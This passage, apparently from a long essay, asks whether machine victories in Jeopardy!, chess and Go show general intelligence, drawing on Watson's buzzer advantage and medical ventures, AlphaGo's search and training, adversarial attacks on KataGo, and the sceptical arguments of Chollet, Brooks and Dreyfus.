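Some of Watson's other mistakes involved the kind of answer required. One clue asked for the "anatomical oddity" of the gymnast George Eyser, who was missing a leg, and Watson answered "leg". Ferrucci blamed the clue's difficult wording, but MIT Technology Review suggested that the problem might be more fundamental than a simple bug, since people know without being told that a leg is not an oddity. Another clue asked for a period in art, and Watson named an artist. IEEE Spectrum reported that the correct answer was on Watson's list with a low probability, so Watson had found the answer but scored it too low.

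### How much of the win was speed?

The two humans usually knew the answers too. In a short demonstration match a month before the broadcast, all three players answered every question correctly, but Watson finished $1,000 ahead of Jennings. Scientific American's *Oh, the humanity* reported that timing decided the match.

Contestants may buzz only when the host has finished reading. Watson received an electronic signal at that moment and, when its confidence was high, could press the buzzer in as little as 10 milliseconds. IBM had at first let it buzz electronically but decided this was too unfair and gave it a mechanical "hand" to press a real button. Shepler, an IBM representative, conceded to The New Republic that the machine would probably still beat a human at buzzing. Watson also could never be locked out for pressing too early.

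Human players did have an advantage at the buzzer, because they could listen to the host's voice and anticipate the signal, which Watson didn't do. Markoff reported that Jennings and Rutter could sometimes buzz with almost no delay, and Rutter said that he had beaten Watson a couple of times. Watson also buzzed more slowly when it was less confident. In a 2011 discussion of the match on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, one commenter accepted that anticipation gave humans an advantage but still thought the buzzer had helped Watson a great deal. He suggested that people may have beaten Watson to the buzzer only when it had not yet found its answer.

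IBM's own figures allow a rough check. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two players of the highest class all tried to buzz, Watson got in first 70% of the time. With equal reflexes it would have been 33%. Suppose Watson tries to answer 70% of clues, as in the 2010 tests, each human tries 85.5%, and their decisions are independent. Suppose also that Watson wins 70% of races against a single opponent, which is probably too low. The first chance to answer then falls as follows:

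| | Watson | Each human |
|---|---|---|
| With Watson's estimated buzzer advantage | 49% of clues | 25% |
| With equal reflexes | 27% of clues | 36% |

This calculation is crude and probably understates how accurate Watson's answers were by January 2011, but the difference is large. With equal reflexes, a machine with Watson's 2010 question-answering ability would have had fewer chances to answer than either human and been right less often when it took them. The lopsided final score is therefore a poor measure of how far Watson's knowledge exceeded Jennings's, and it may not have exceeded his at all.

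But speed was no use without good answers. A machine that always buzzed first but had PIQUANT's 13% precision would lose an average of 74 cents for every dollar a clue was worth. Watson needed to answer nearly as well as the champions for its speed on the buzzer to make up the difference.

*Quizbowl* (2019), a paper named after a competition popular with American students, argues that the competition is better for research than Jeopardy! because players may interrupt the question. After each word they must decide whether they have heard enough to answer, so someone who knows more can buzz earlier. A machine's faster reaction on the buzzer matters much less when its opponent has already answered halfway through the question.

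### Which parts belonged to the quiz?

Some of Watson's skill was useful only on *Jeopardy!*. Tesauro and colleagues studied about 3,000 past episodes and found that Daily Doubles were usually in the lower rows of the board and most often in the first column. Watson used these patterns to look for them. It also calculated its bets precisely. In one position where a player was far behind, it recommended betting $4,900 instead of $5,000, because the $100 difference kept open the chance of a tie.

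In IBM's simulations, better betting, buzzing and choice of clues raised Watson's win rate from 50% to 70% without any improvement in its answers. The simulator contained no language, only the probabilities that each player would buzz and be right. Even so, before the practice games against champions, it predicted that Watson would win 72.4% of them, and Watson won 70.9%. Tesauro and colleagues hoped to use the same general method, simulating a situation and learning which decisions work best, in health care, pricing and security. The method would transfer to those fields, but Watson's Jeopardy! strategy would not.

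The language components were less specialised. Programs that parse a sentence, compare two passages or check whether a city is in Asia have many uses, and the team preferred such reusable tools to knowledge written for one type of question. Watson found answers to fewer than 2% of clues in ready-made databases, so it was not just looking up quiz facts in a table.

But IBM and the show's producers also agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound and clues that needed spoken instructions from the host. In a category called "Decode the Postal Codes", for example, the host explains that each word is made of two postal abbreviations and that contestants must name the states. The answer to "Vain" is then Virginia and Indiana. People can hear a rule like this for the first time and apply it seconds later. Leaving out the clues with spoken instructions was significant because general intelligence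 mostly means being able to deal with a task that nobody prepared you for. Such clues might have been a better test of this ability in Watson than another hundred ordinary ones.

### The question-answering test

IBM tested DeepQA on another task, answering questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which runs the government evaluation that PIQUANT had been built for. TREC questions also ask for facts, but in much plainer language than *Jeopardy!* clues. In 2008 the team worked with Carnegie Mellon University to add components that already suited TREC, some from PIQUANT and some from OpenEphyra, a system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon. They also retrained DeepQA's answer ranking on TREC questions. Finding and adding the components took a few weeks.

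| | Accuracy on TREC questions |
|---|---|
| PIQUANT (2005) and OpenEphyra (2007) | under 50% |
| DeepQA in 2008, before adaptation | about 35% |
| DeepQA in 2008, after adaptation | over 60% |
| DeepQA in 2010, before adaptation | 51% |
| DeepQA in 2010, after adaptation | 67% |

After adaptation, DeepQA beat both older systems on the task they were built for. The older systems did much worse on *Jeopardy!*, answering fewer than 15% of clues correctly. This is good evidence that DeepQA's method carried over to another task.

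The rise from 35% to 51% is perhaps more interesting. Both figures are for DeepQA before the team adapted it to TREC, and in the two years between them the team had mainly been trying to win at *Jeopardy!*. Some of what made Watson better at the quiz apparently also made it better at other factual questions, which is the stronger kind of transfer.

Watson had transferred only to a similar task, though. In both tasks, the system receives a question, searches a collection of texts and returns a short fact that can be checked against a list of right answers. The team ran the test themselves, and they point out that it was only one experiment. The result supports calling Watson a general design for answering factual questions rather than just a quiz machine, but that is still far short of general intelligence.

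Ferrucci and colleagues called DeepQA "an effective and extensible architecture" for question answering, but said that *Jeopardy!* did not cover every aspect of the problem. They thought Deep Blue might have settled the problem of computer chess, but that Watson would not settle question answering. They had already begun adapting it to medicine and business. IBM had larger ambitions. Markoff wrote that the company saw the match as proof of a big step toward machines that understand people and respond to them, and that its executives were talking with an electronics retailer about a version for shoppers.

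### Watson in medicine

Medicine was the most prominent test of those ambitions. In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a tool to help doctors choose cancer treatments. By 2016 the project had cost about $62 million, according to an audit by the University of Texas System, which includes the hospital. The hospital never put the tool into regular clinical use and let the work with IBM lapse.

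The audit was about contracts and spending, although it is often cited as proof that Watson could not do medicine. The auditors criticised how the hospital had bought and paid for the work, and said their findings were not a judgement on the system's scientific merit. MD Anderson had also moved to a new electronic records system during the project, and nobody had connected the advisor to it. Without access to current records, even an excellent program would be of little use to a doctor.

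IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Researchers elsewhere compared its recommendations with those of local specialists. In a 2018 study of 638 breast cancer cases in Bangalore, the specialists' choice was among the options the product rated acceptable 93% of the time. A South Korean study of colon cancer from the same year found agreement in only about half the cases.

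Neither result is much evidence of whether the advice was good. Specialists in two countries can reasonably disagree because their available drugs, insurance rules or patients differ, and a program could agree with its local doctors every time without any patient living longer. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that were more worrying. According to the documents, the product had made unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and its training had relied on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records.

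In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The sale was a commercial retreat, but it is poor evidence about DeepQA, the system that played *Jeopardy!*. IBM had put the Watson name on a wide range of other products, and the business included large collections of health data and imaging software from companies IBM had bought.

One explanation for these disappointments is that Watson was too narrow, so skill at a quiz did not prepare it for medicine. A rival explanation is that the data were poor, the software did not fit into doctors' working day, and IBM's marketing promised too much too soon. Good evidence supports the rival explanation. MD Anderson's change of records system would have obstructed any product, and if IBM had sold Watson less ambitiously, it might have been a modest research tool that nobody called a failure.

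But the trouble with data is partly a form of narrowness. The *Jeopardy!* team could test Watson on thousands of old clues, each with one short, accepted answer. In three years they ran more than 5,500 experiments and kept the changes that raised its score. A cancer patient's record may be incomplete or contradictory, the right treatment may be in dispute, and the result may take years to appear. Doctors cope with these conditions to some extent, but a system that needs a large answer key to improve will struggle with any job without one.

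A better way to test whether Watson was too narrow would be to give an adapted version complete records and medical questions on which specialists already agreed. If it still did badly, the cause would more likely be the system's limits, but if it did well, the hospital's records and IBM's promises would be more to blame.

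## How did Deep Blue and AlphaGo win, and how far did their methods carry?

Chess and Go suit a team that needs known answers to improve its system even better than *Jeopardy!* does. The rules determine who has won, so a computer can play both sides of a game and get the result without human help. Deep Blue's builders made little use of this and relied mainly on chess experts, but AlphaGo's builders used it on an enormous scale. This ability to get results from the rules alone largely explains which later problems AlphaGo's methods helped with.

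### Deep Blue's search and evaluation

Deep Blue looked ahead and evaluated the positions it reached. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes programs for draughts and Othello that used the same approach. Like earlier tournament programs, Deep Blue assumed that the opponent would always make the best reply.

Assuming that the opponent will choose the best reply saves work. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game even whatever the opponent does. It then looks at another move and finds a reply that would win the program's queen. It can drop the second move without checking other replies, because the opponent needs only one good reply. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes which move the search picks. With 35 possible moves a turn, there are about 2.3 trillion sequences eight turns long. If the program happens to try the best moves first, pruning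 cuts that to about 3 million.

Deep Blue had 480 chips designed for chess and examined about 200 million positions a second. It usually searched six to eight moves ahead, and twenty or more in some positions.

To judge a position, Deep Blue used an evaluation function with about 8,000 parts, many of them for special situations. The function weighed, for instance, a safe king against more space on the board. IBM's team set many of the function's weights by analysing thousands of master games, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped adjust the program before the 1997 match. Deep Blue also had a library of openings and a database of solved endgames.

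Deep Blue's search would work for many two-player games, but its evaluation function worked only for chess. Another game needed a new evaluation function, and nobody could write a good one for Go. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech article on the tenth anniversary of the Lee Sedol match, explains why. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting the pieces. In Go, every stone is worth the same and the game depends on which groups will survive and connect, so programs could not reliably determine whether they were winning.

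### AlphaGo's networks

In 2006 the programmer Rémi Coulom found a way to choose moves without an evaluation function. His program played many quick random games from the current position to the end and recorded which first moves won most often. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, brought Go programs to the level of good amateurs, but they could beat top professionals only by starting with four extra stones. In 2014 Coulom guessed that a win without extra stones might take another ten years, but according to SMARTmania it took about a year and a half.

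DeepMind's engineers kept the tree search and added neural networks to guide it. Dean (2026), who teaches reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) at Cornell University, says in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that most of the pieces would be familiar to students in a course on the subject. The networks were of a type that had recently done well at recognising photographs, and they processed the Go board much like a small picture.

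The policy network gives a probability to each possible move. The engineers first trained it to imitate strong players, using about 30 million of their moves from an online Go server. Playing without search, this imitation policy won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older program that used Monte Carlo tree search.

The engineers then improved a copy of the network through self-play, in which the current version played against earlier ones. If the current version won, training made all the moves it had chosen slightly more likely, and if it lost, slightly less likely. This is crude, because a player can make many excellent moves and still lose, but over enough games good moves turn up more often in wins. After more than a million games, the improved network beat the Go program Pachi 85% of the time.

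The value network estimates who will win from a given position. Games between perfect players would have been the ideal training data, but none exist, so the engineers had the self-play policy play another 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict the result. If z is the result of a game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate from the sampled position, training adjusts the network to minimize the average of (z − v)².

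This gave AlphaGo the way of evaluating positions that earlier Go programs had lacked, without an expert having to list what makes a position good. The rules of the game were a great advantage here, because they let DeepMind generate 30 million positions with known results using only computing time.

### How the search chose a move

Before each move, AlphaGo searched possible continuations many times. Each search started from the current position and followed moves AlphaGo had already considered until it reached a new position. The value network estimated who was winning there, and for some positions a faster, weaker policy also played the game to the end to give a second estimate. AlphaGo then used the result to update the average value and visit count of every move along the path.

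At each step of that walk, it took the move with the highest score under a rule of this form:

score = estimated value + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

P is the probability the policy network gives the move, "visits" is how often the search has tried it, and "total visits" is the sum of visits to all the moves in that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that look promising but the search has rarely tried.

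Suppose only two moves are worth considering, and c is 1:

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| P | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Visits so far | 10 | 2 |
| Bonus | 0.6 × √12 / 11 = 0.189 | 0.1 × √12 / 3 = 0.115 |
| Score | 0.689 | 0.635 |

The search tries A again, although B has the higher estimated value. B's estimate rests on only two visits, and the policy network gives the move a low probability. But every visit to A reduces A's bonus and slightly increases B's. If the estimated values stayed the same, A would get the next five visits and B the one after that. The two moves would have the same number of visits after about 2,500 in total, and B would have more from then on. AlphaGo played the move with the most visits, so it would choose A after a short search and B after a long one.

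This helps explain the most famous move of the match with Lee Sedol, the 37th of the second game. Professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. The imitation policy put the chance that a strong human would play it at about 1 in 10,000, and Lee said afterwards, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Under the rule above, a move with such a low P gets almost no bonus. The search must have kept returning to it because it led to positions that AlphaGo rated highly, so on that move, at least, AlphaGo had gone beyond copying people.

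A surprising move is weak evidence by itself, though. In the first game of the 1997 match, a bug made Deep Blue play a move at random, and Kasparov reportedly took it for a sign of superior intelligence. Move 37 is better evidence because we know roughly how AlphaGo chose it and it helped win the game.

SMARTmania reports that AlphaGo evaluated roughly a thousand times fewer positions than Deep Blue. McCarthy had complained that chess programs examined moves that any human player would reject without thinking. AlphaGo partly met this objection because its policy network let it ignore most such moves.

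### From one game to many

AlphaGo's successors needed less and less human input. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, starting from random play. A search usually finds better moves than the policy network would pick alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices. The improved network then made the next search better, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat an older version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

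David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, gives an interesting detail in an interview excerpted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Go players have refined certain opening sequences over many centuries. AlphaGo Zero found such sequences for itself, then gradually dropped some of them in favour of openings that people didn't know. (The speed of this progress also became evidence in a long-running debate about superintelligence between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson.)

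In 2018, AlphaZero used the same procedure for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In 2020, MuZero played these games and Atari video games. Its designers did not give it the rules to plan with, so it learned to predict how good the results of a series of moves would be and used those predictions in its search. It still had to learn from playing real games.

| | Games | What people supplied | What had to start afresh |
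|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | The rules and about 30 million human moves | Everything |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | The rules | A new network, starting from random play |
| AlphaZero (2018) | Go, chess, shogi | The rules of each game | A separate network for each game |
| MuZero (2020) | Go, chess, shogi, Atari games | Games to practise on, but no rules for planning | A separate network for each game |

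The name "AlphaZero" refers to both a training procedure and the separate players it produced for three games. Unlike a person, who might know all three games, each player knew only one. The network that had mastered chess was no help with Go. Watson arguably did better in this respect, since some of its *Jeopardy!* skill carried over to the TREC questions, although those were much more like *Jeopardy!* clues than chess is like Go.

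Still, the procedure had become far more general. Deep Blue's team needed years and a grandmaster's help to produce an evaluation function for one game. According to Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, AlphaZero could produce one for chess within hours and beat the best specialised chess programs of the time. Plaat describes this history as progress from narrow intelligence towards "somewhat more general intelligence". That fairly describes the methods, but each trained player was as narrow as before.

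Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, writes that AlphaZero taught itself to master any two-player game in which both players can see the whole position. Its published successes were in three such games. The procedure may well work for many others, but each would need a newly trained player. The claim is also about games with fixed rules, a clear result and unlimited opportunity to practise.

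### The hole in KataGo's game

Even within Go, skill of this kind turned out to be less general than it looked. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did, and people generally regard it as the strongest Go program available. In July 2026 it played Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, to mark ten years since Lee's match. Shin won two games to one, but he had a two-stone advantage at the start of each game. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as saying before the match that it was "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that even afterwards he was not sure he could consistently win with two extra stones.

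Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it won without any handicap. The program, called the adversary, practised by playing many games against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and it learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

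The first version of the adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. These wins were close to a technicality, and the researchers stopped the attack completely by forbidding KataGo to pass in such positions.

The researchers then repeated the training, and the adversary found a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search helped only partly. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

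Human amateurs could beat the adversary, but it had learned about one weakness in KataGo. In most of the games, KataGo estimated its chances of winning at over 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before. Watson had at least given "Toronto" a low confidence score, whereas KataGo's estimates gave no warning, which is much closer to what worried Kasparov about using such machines in medicine.

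People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players later beat several other strong Go programs in the same way.

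KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the trap was already under way. The old adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different form of the trap to win 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One was the KataGo developer's own, after more than a year of extra training. A new adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games by getting it to give away two stones for no reason, although KataGo was using only 512 visits per move. Another adversary used a larger ring to win 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

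They also tried nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to resist the latest attack and the adversary then searched for a new one. Afterwards, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. As a third defence, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, another design from image recognition. It was also vulnerable to the ring attack. The researchers suspect that self-play itself may be the cause, because a program that plays only against its own style is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose.

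These results are from 2022 to 2024, and later versions of KataGo may be harder to trap. The Shin match doesn't show whether they are, because Shin won the deciding game through ordinary good play, avoiding complicated fighting and building solid territory.

The test was arguably unfair, because no human champion has ever faced an opponent who had practised against a frozen copy of her brain, and people have blind spots too. This is a good reason not to conclude that KataGo "can't really play Go". But a human champion would not lose her ring of stones in 970 games out of 1,000. She would see what had happened after the first few losses and apply the lesson to rings of any size. KataGo's developer could supply many examples of the trap, and the program still failed on variations that a human novice can learn to handle. If general intelligence includes learning from a few examples and applying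 the lesson elsewhere, KataGo had very little of that ability, even in Go, which it played better than any human.

### Which scientific successes came from AlphaGo?

In his essay, published in March 2026 for the anniversary of the match, Hassabis argues that AlphaGo showed DeepMind had the techniques to start on real scientific problems, and he links it to a long list of later successes. He knows the history first-hand, but he has an obvious interest in presenting it as one continuous success. The essay is also imprecise in places. He says AlphaGo played "hundreds of thousands" of games against itself, while Dean gives over a million to train the policy and 30 million more for the value network.

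The strongest case on his list is AlphaProof, which learned to prove mathematical statements using a language model combined with AlphaZero's methods of search and reinforcement learning. Together with another system, AlphaGeometry 2, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. AlphaProof writes its proofs in a formal language, so a computer can check every step and confirm success without a mathematician, much as it can confirm a win in a game.

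Dean agrees that AlphaProof descends from AlphaGo, and she adds several less famous systems. AlphaTensor searched for quicker ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), AlphaDev for faster sorting routines, and AlphaChip for better arrangements of the components on a chip. She says such specialised versions of the method brought improvements of 5 to 30%. The more general MuZero approach improved part of YouTube's video compression by about 4%, and the use of memory on chips by a similar amount.

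Gains like these can be worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, and they are evidence that the method was useful outside games. Each of these problems also resembles a game in an important way, since a computer can try a solution, measure how good it is and try again as many times as needed. The engineers still had to present each problem in a suitable form and train a system for it.

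Dean does not think that AlphaFold, the best-known item on the list, inherited AlphaGo's ideas. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for 50 years. It came from the same laboratory as AlphaGo, with the same ambition, and also uses neural networks. But it learned mainly from structures that biologists had already worked out by experiment, not from self-play, and it does not use AlphaGo's tree search. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, and Hassabis reports that more than 3 million researchers use its database of predicted structures.

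Hassabis says that AlphaGo's success in the huge space of possible Go games demonstrated the potential of AI for complex problems in the physical world, but he does not say which of AlphaGo's techniques AlphaFold used. His claim may well be true as an account of DeepMind's history, since a famous victory can give a laboratory confidence and money and help it recruit good people. In that case, though, the win is evidence that DeepMind was a capable laboratory, not that a machine that plays Go has made progress towards understanding proteins.

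Hassabis's comparison of AlphaGo with AlphaEvolve is also loose. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to computer programs, and the system keeps the ones that score well. Hassabis likens this to AlphaGo's search for the best move, but Dean again sees no inheritance of ideas. Both systems search, but that is weak evidence of a link because Deep Blue and satnavs search too. Hassabis also calls AlphaEvolve's discovery of a new way to multiply matrices its own "Move 37 moment". AlphaTensor had already found new methods for that task using AlphaGo's approach, so DeepMind made progress on the same problem with two quite different techniques. Success at matrix multiplication therefore doesn't by itself show which technique a system inherited.

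Hassabis also cites an "AI co-scientist", in which several programs debate scientific ideas. He says it draws on principles of search and reasoning from AlphaGo, but doesn't say how. In a trial at Imperial College London, it produced a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers had already spent years developing and testing. The trial was only possible because people had done the experiments. Nobody could have told the system straight away whether a new hypothesis was right.

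Hassabis, who gives the most enthusiastic account of AlphaGo's legacy, calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" and says that bigger breakthroughs will need general systems. So even he does not claim that these successes were examples of general intelligence.

### AlphaGo and language models

The systems that people now discuss as candidates for AGI are built around language models. Chris Maddison, an early member of the AlphaGo team now at the University of Toronto, thinks that language models differ from AlphaGo in some ways but share its underlying technology. VietNamNet's *10 năm AlphaGo*, an anniversary article in Vietnamese, identifies that technology as neural networks.

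AlphaGo's use of neural networks doesn't make it the ancestor of language models, because DeepMind had adopted a type of network that had already succeeded with photographs. The match was a spectacular demonstration of what neural networks could do, and it may have persuaded many people to invest in them. AlphaGo can be called influential for that reason, but this isn't evidence that anything specific to playing Go was useful for language.

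Language models resemble AlphaGo more closely in how they are trained. A language model starts by imitating human writing, as AlphaGo's policy network started by imitating human moves. Developers of current "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. AlphaGo's policy network improved in the same basic way after winning or losing a game. But AlphaGo used a standard learning rule, so the training of reasoning models may share earlier origins with AlphaGo's rather than derive from it.

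Hassabis writes that an advanced version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad with "an approach inspired by AlphaGo", and that the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He doesn't name the techniques, so outsiders can't tell whether he means tree search, reinforcement learning or something more general.

Tree search is the hardest part to carry over to language models. Its rule for choosing moves depends on counting how often the search has tried each one. This works in Go because there are only about 250 possible moves a turn and the search returns to the promising ones repeatedly. A language model chooses each word fragment from tens of thousands, and two lines of reasoning hardly ever pass through exactly the same text. Most of the counts would stay at zero or one, and the averages the rule relies on would mean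 very little. Formal proofs are more manageable because their steps are exact, which is one reason AlphaZero's search suited AlphaProof.

Language models also have a much wider range, and this difference matters more for the question of general intelligence. One trained language model can summarise a contract, translate a letter and write a program, whereas DeepMind had to train a new AlphaZero network to move from chess to shogi. The language model's range comes largely from the enormous variety of text it learned from, and AlphaGo had nothing comparable. The kind of reinforcement learning that AlphaGo made famous has since helped these models become much better at tasks where a computer can check the answer. Anyone who took the 2016 match as a sign that this training would be useful well beyond Go was right, but the match gave much less reason to expect a single system that could do many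 different things.

Hassabis thinks AGI will need to combine Gemini's knowledge of the world, AlphaGo's search and planning methods, and the ability to use specialised tools such as AlphaFold. He says a truly creative machine would have to pass a harder test than Move 37 by inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just a new strategy for it. AlphaGo could find out whether a strategy worked by playing the game to the end, but nobody has written a rule that a computer could use to judge whether a new game is elegant.

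## Why might a win at one task say little about others?

Anyone who plays Go as well as Lee Sedol can also read a newspaper, cross a busy road and learn a new card game. AlphaGo could do none of these things. The main sceptical argument starts from this difference and has three premises:

1. In people, great skill at a game such as chess comes with many other abilities.
2. People who see a machine win tend to assume that it has those abilities too.
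3. A machine can reach the same skill without them.

So a machine's win doesn't show that it has the abilities we would expect of a human winner. This conclusion depends only on the third premise. The first two explain why it is so easy to assume that a win does show those abilities.

Watson's answer of "Toronto" to a clue about a U.S. city is a small example. As The New Atlantis pointed out, anyone who knows about Toronto's airports also knows that it isn't a U.S. city. But Watson could connect Toronto with the clue and still give its country very little weight.

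### From general ability to chess, but not back

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet explains why skill is such good evidence of general ability in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using a general ability to learn that would have worked for many other things too. We can therefore safely infer this ability from a person's skill, but not from a machine's if the machine acquired the skill in some other way.

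Allen Newell thought that chess involved planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Chollet agrees that it does in humans. People with these general abilities can apply them to chess, but "there is no clear path from the specific to the general", because a machine can play well by taking shortcuts that have little to do with human thought. Playing chess well therefore doesn't show that a machine has these abilities, just as making toast doesn't show that a toaster can cook.

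Chollet describes two ways engineers can give a program skill at a task without giving it general ability. One is to put their own knowledge into the program. If an engineer solves an intelligence-test puzzle and writes a program that outputs the answer, the program will get full marks, but only the engineer has shown any intelligence. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper a proof is written on. He thinks people who complain about the AI effect confuse the researchers' intelligence with the program those researchers produced.

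The other way is to use more data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, with a good move for each. In a new situation, it would find the most similar stored one and copy the move. With enough examples it could play very well, and a computer can generate as many as anyone wants. But another million examples would not help it play a different game.

Real systems are more sophisticated than this, but some have had a similar weakness. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It could use only 16 of the more than 100 characters in the game. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find ways to beat it reliably. KataGo also plays at a superhuman level, but its weakness against rings of stones shows that it lacks the flexibility we would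 expect from a person that good.

Chollet accepts that a program trained on data may be intelligent, but he thinks its skill at the task it trained on can't settle whether it is.

### What observers assume

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives the best-known account of the second premise in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). He uses "performance" for what a machine does on a particular task, and "competence" for the wider ability that a person who did the same thing would have. A chess program can outperform any human, but the programs Brooks had in mind could not explain why one type of move is generally better than another, or teach a beginner except by playing against her. He therefore denies that they are competent even at chess.

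His other example is a program that correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who could do that would also know roughly where the baby was in the picture and that babies have two eyes above a mouth. The 2015 program lacked both kinds of knowledge, and it might have labeled a collage of baby parts as a baby. It would also have been useless for guiding a robot to hold a bottle in the right place. Programs that outline the objects in a photograph have since become common, so machines can gain some of the missing abilities later. But researchers had to work on those abilities as well, because learning to label photographs did not provide them.

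One of the laws in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* is that people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its general competence in related areas, and usually overestimate it wildly. Brooks adds that people often correct a machine's mistakes without noticing. If three of a search engine's ten results are useless, the user ignores them. When a robot vacuum gets stuck, its owner picks it up. Both machines look more capable than they would if they had to work alone.

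Brooks relied on long experience, but researchers have also run experiments. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. The researchers had chosen AI systems that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners.

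A third of the participants never saw the real scores. In this group, those with a human partner guessed on average that the partner had got 0.8 more questions right than they had, while those with an AI partner guessed 3 more. Participants also expected an AI's performance to vary less than a human's from one kind of question to another. Those who saw the scores adjusted their estimates quickly, but at the end they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above similarly accurate humans.

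This differs slightly from the second premise, because the participants expected the AI to be better than a person and more consistent across topics, rather than simply treating it as a person. That is a worse mistake for the sceptic's purposes, since someone who expects a machine to be equally good at everything will infer far too much from a single win.

People also have trouble predicting a machine's performance on one task from its performance on another. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes research in which people made such predictions well for other humans but badly for language models. It also cites Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people expect the same things to be difficult for a language model as for a human. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks,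 of people generalising from a model's right and wrong answers. They found that models such as GPT-4 can do worse on the questions people choose to use them for, because people's expectations often don't match the models' real strengths.

A more recent experiment suggests that the habit may weaken with familiarity. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested whether an AI tool's mistakes on easy tasks would put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. It found that more mistakes made people less willing to use the tool. The difficulty of the tasks made no clear difference to what they would pay for the tool, but it did affect how well they expected the tool to perform. In an exploratory analysis, the effect of difficulty was concentrated among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

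*Position* (2024), a paper criticising claims about AGI, argues that experts make this mistake too, because people find it easiest to reason about an unfamiliar agent from their own experience as humans, and because experts are under pressure to look as if they understand their systems. This is plausible, but the experiments above mostly tested ordinary users, so they don't show how large the effect is among researchers.

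### The monkey and the moon

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had lost to MacHack, rejected the idea that a win at one task is a first step toward general intelligence. He called it the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to believe that AI researchers have been moving along a single continuum since their earliest programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, brings them closer to general intelligence. Someone who believes this could accept that Deep Blue had only one ability and still count its win as progress, because machines might acquire general intelligence one ability at a time.

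Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get closer to the moon, and a graph of its height might rise for years as it finds taller trees. But no tree reaches the moon, and getting there requires coming down and building something else. Dreyfus thought that AI reached a similar limit at the problem of common sense.

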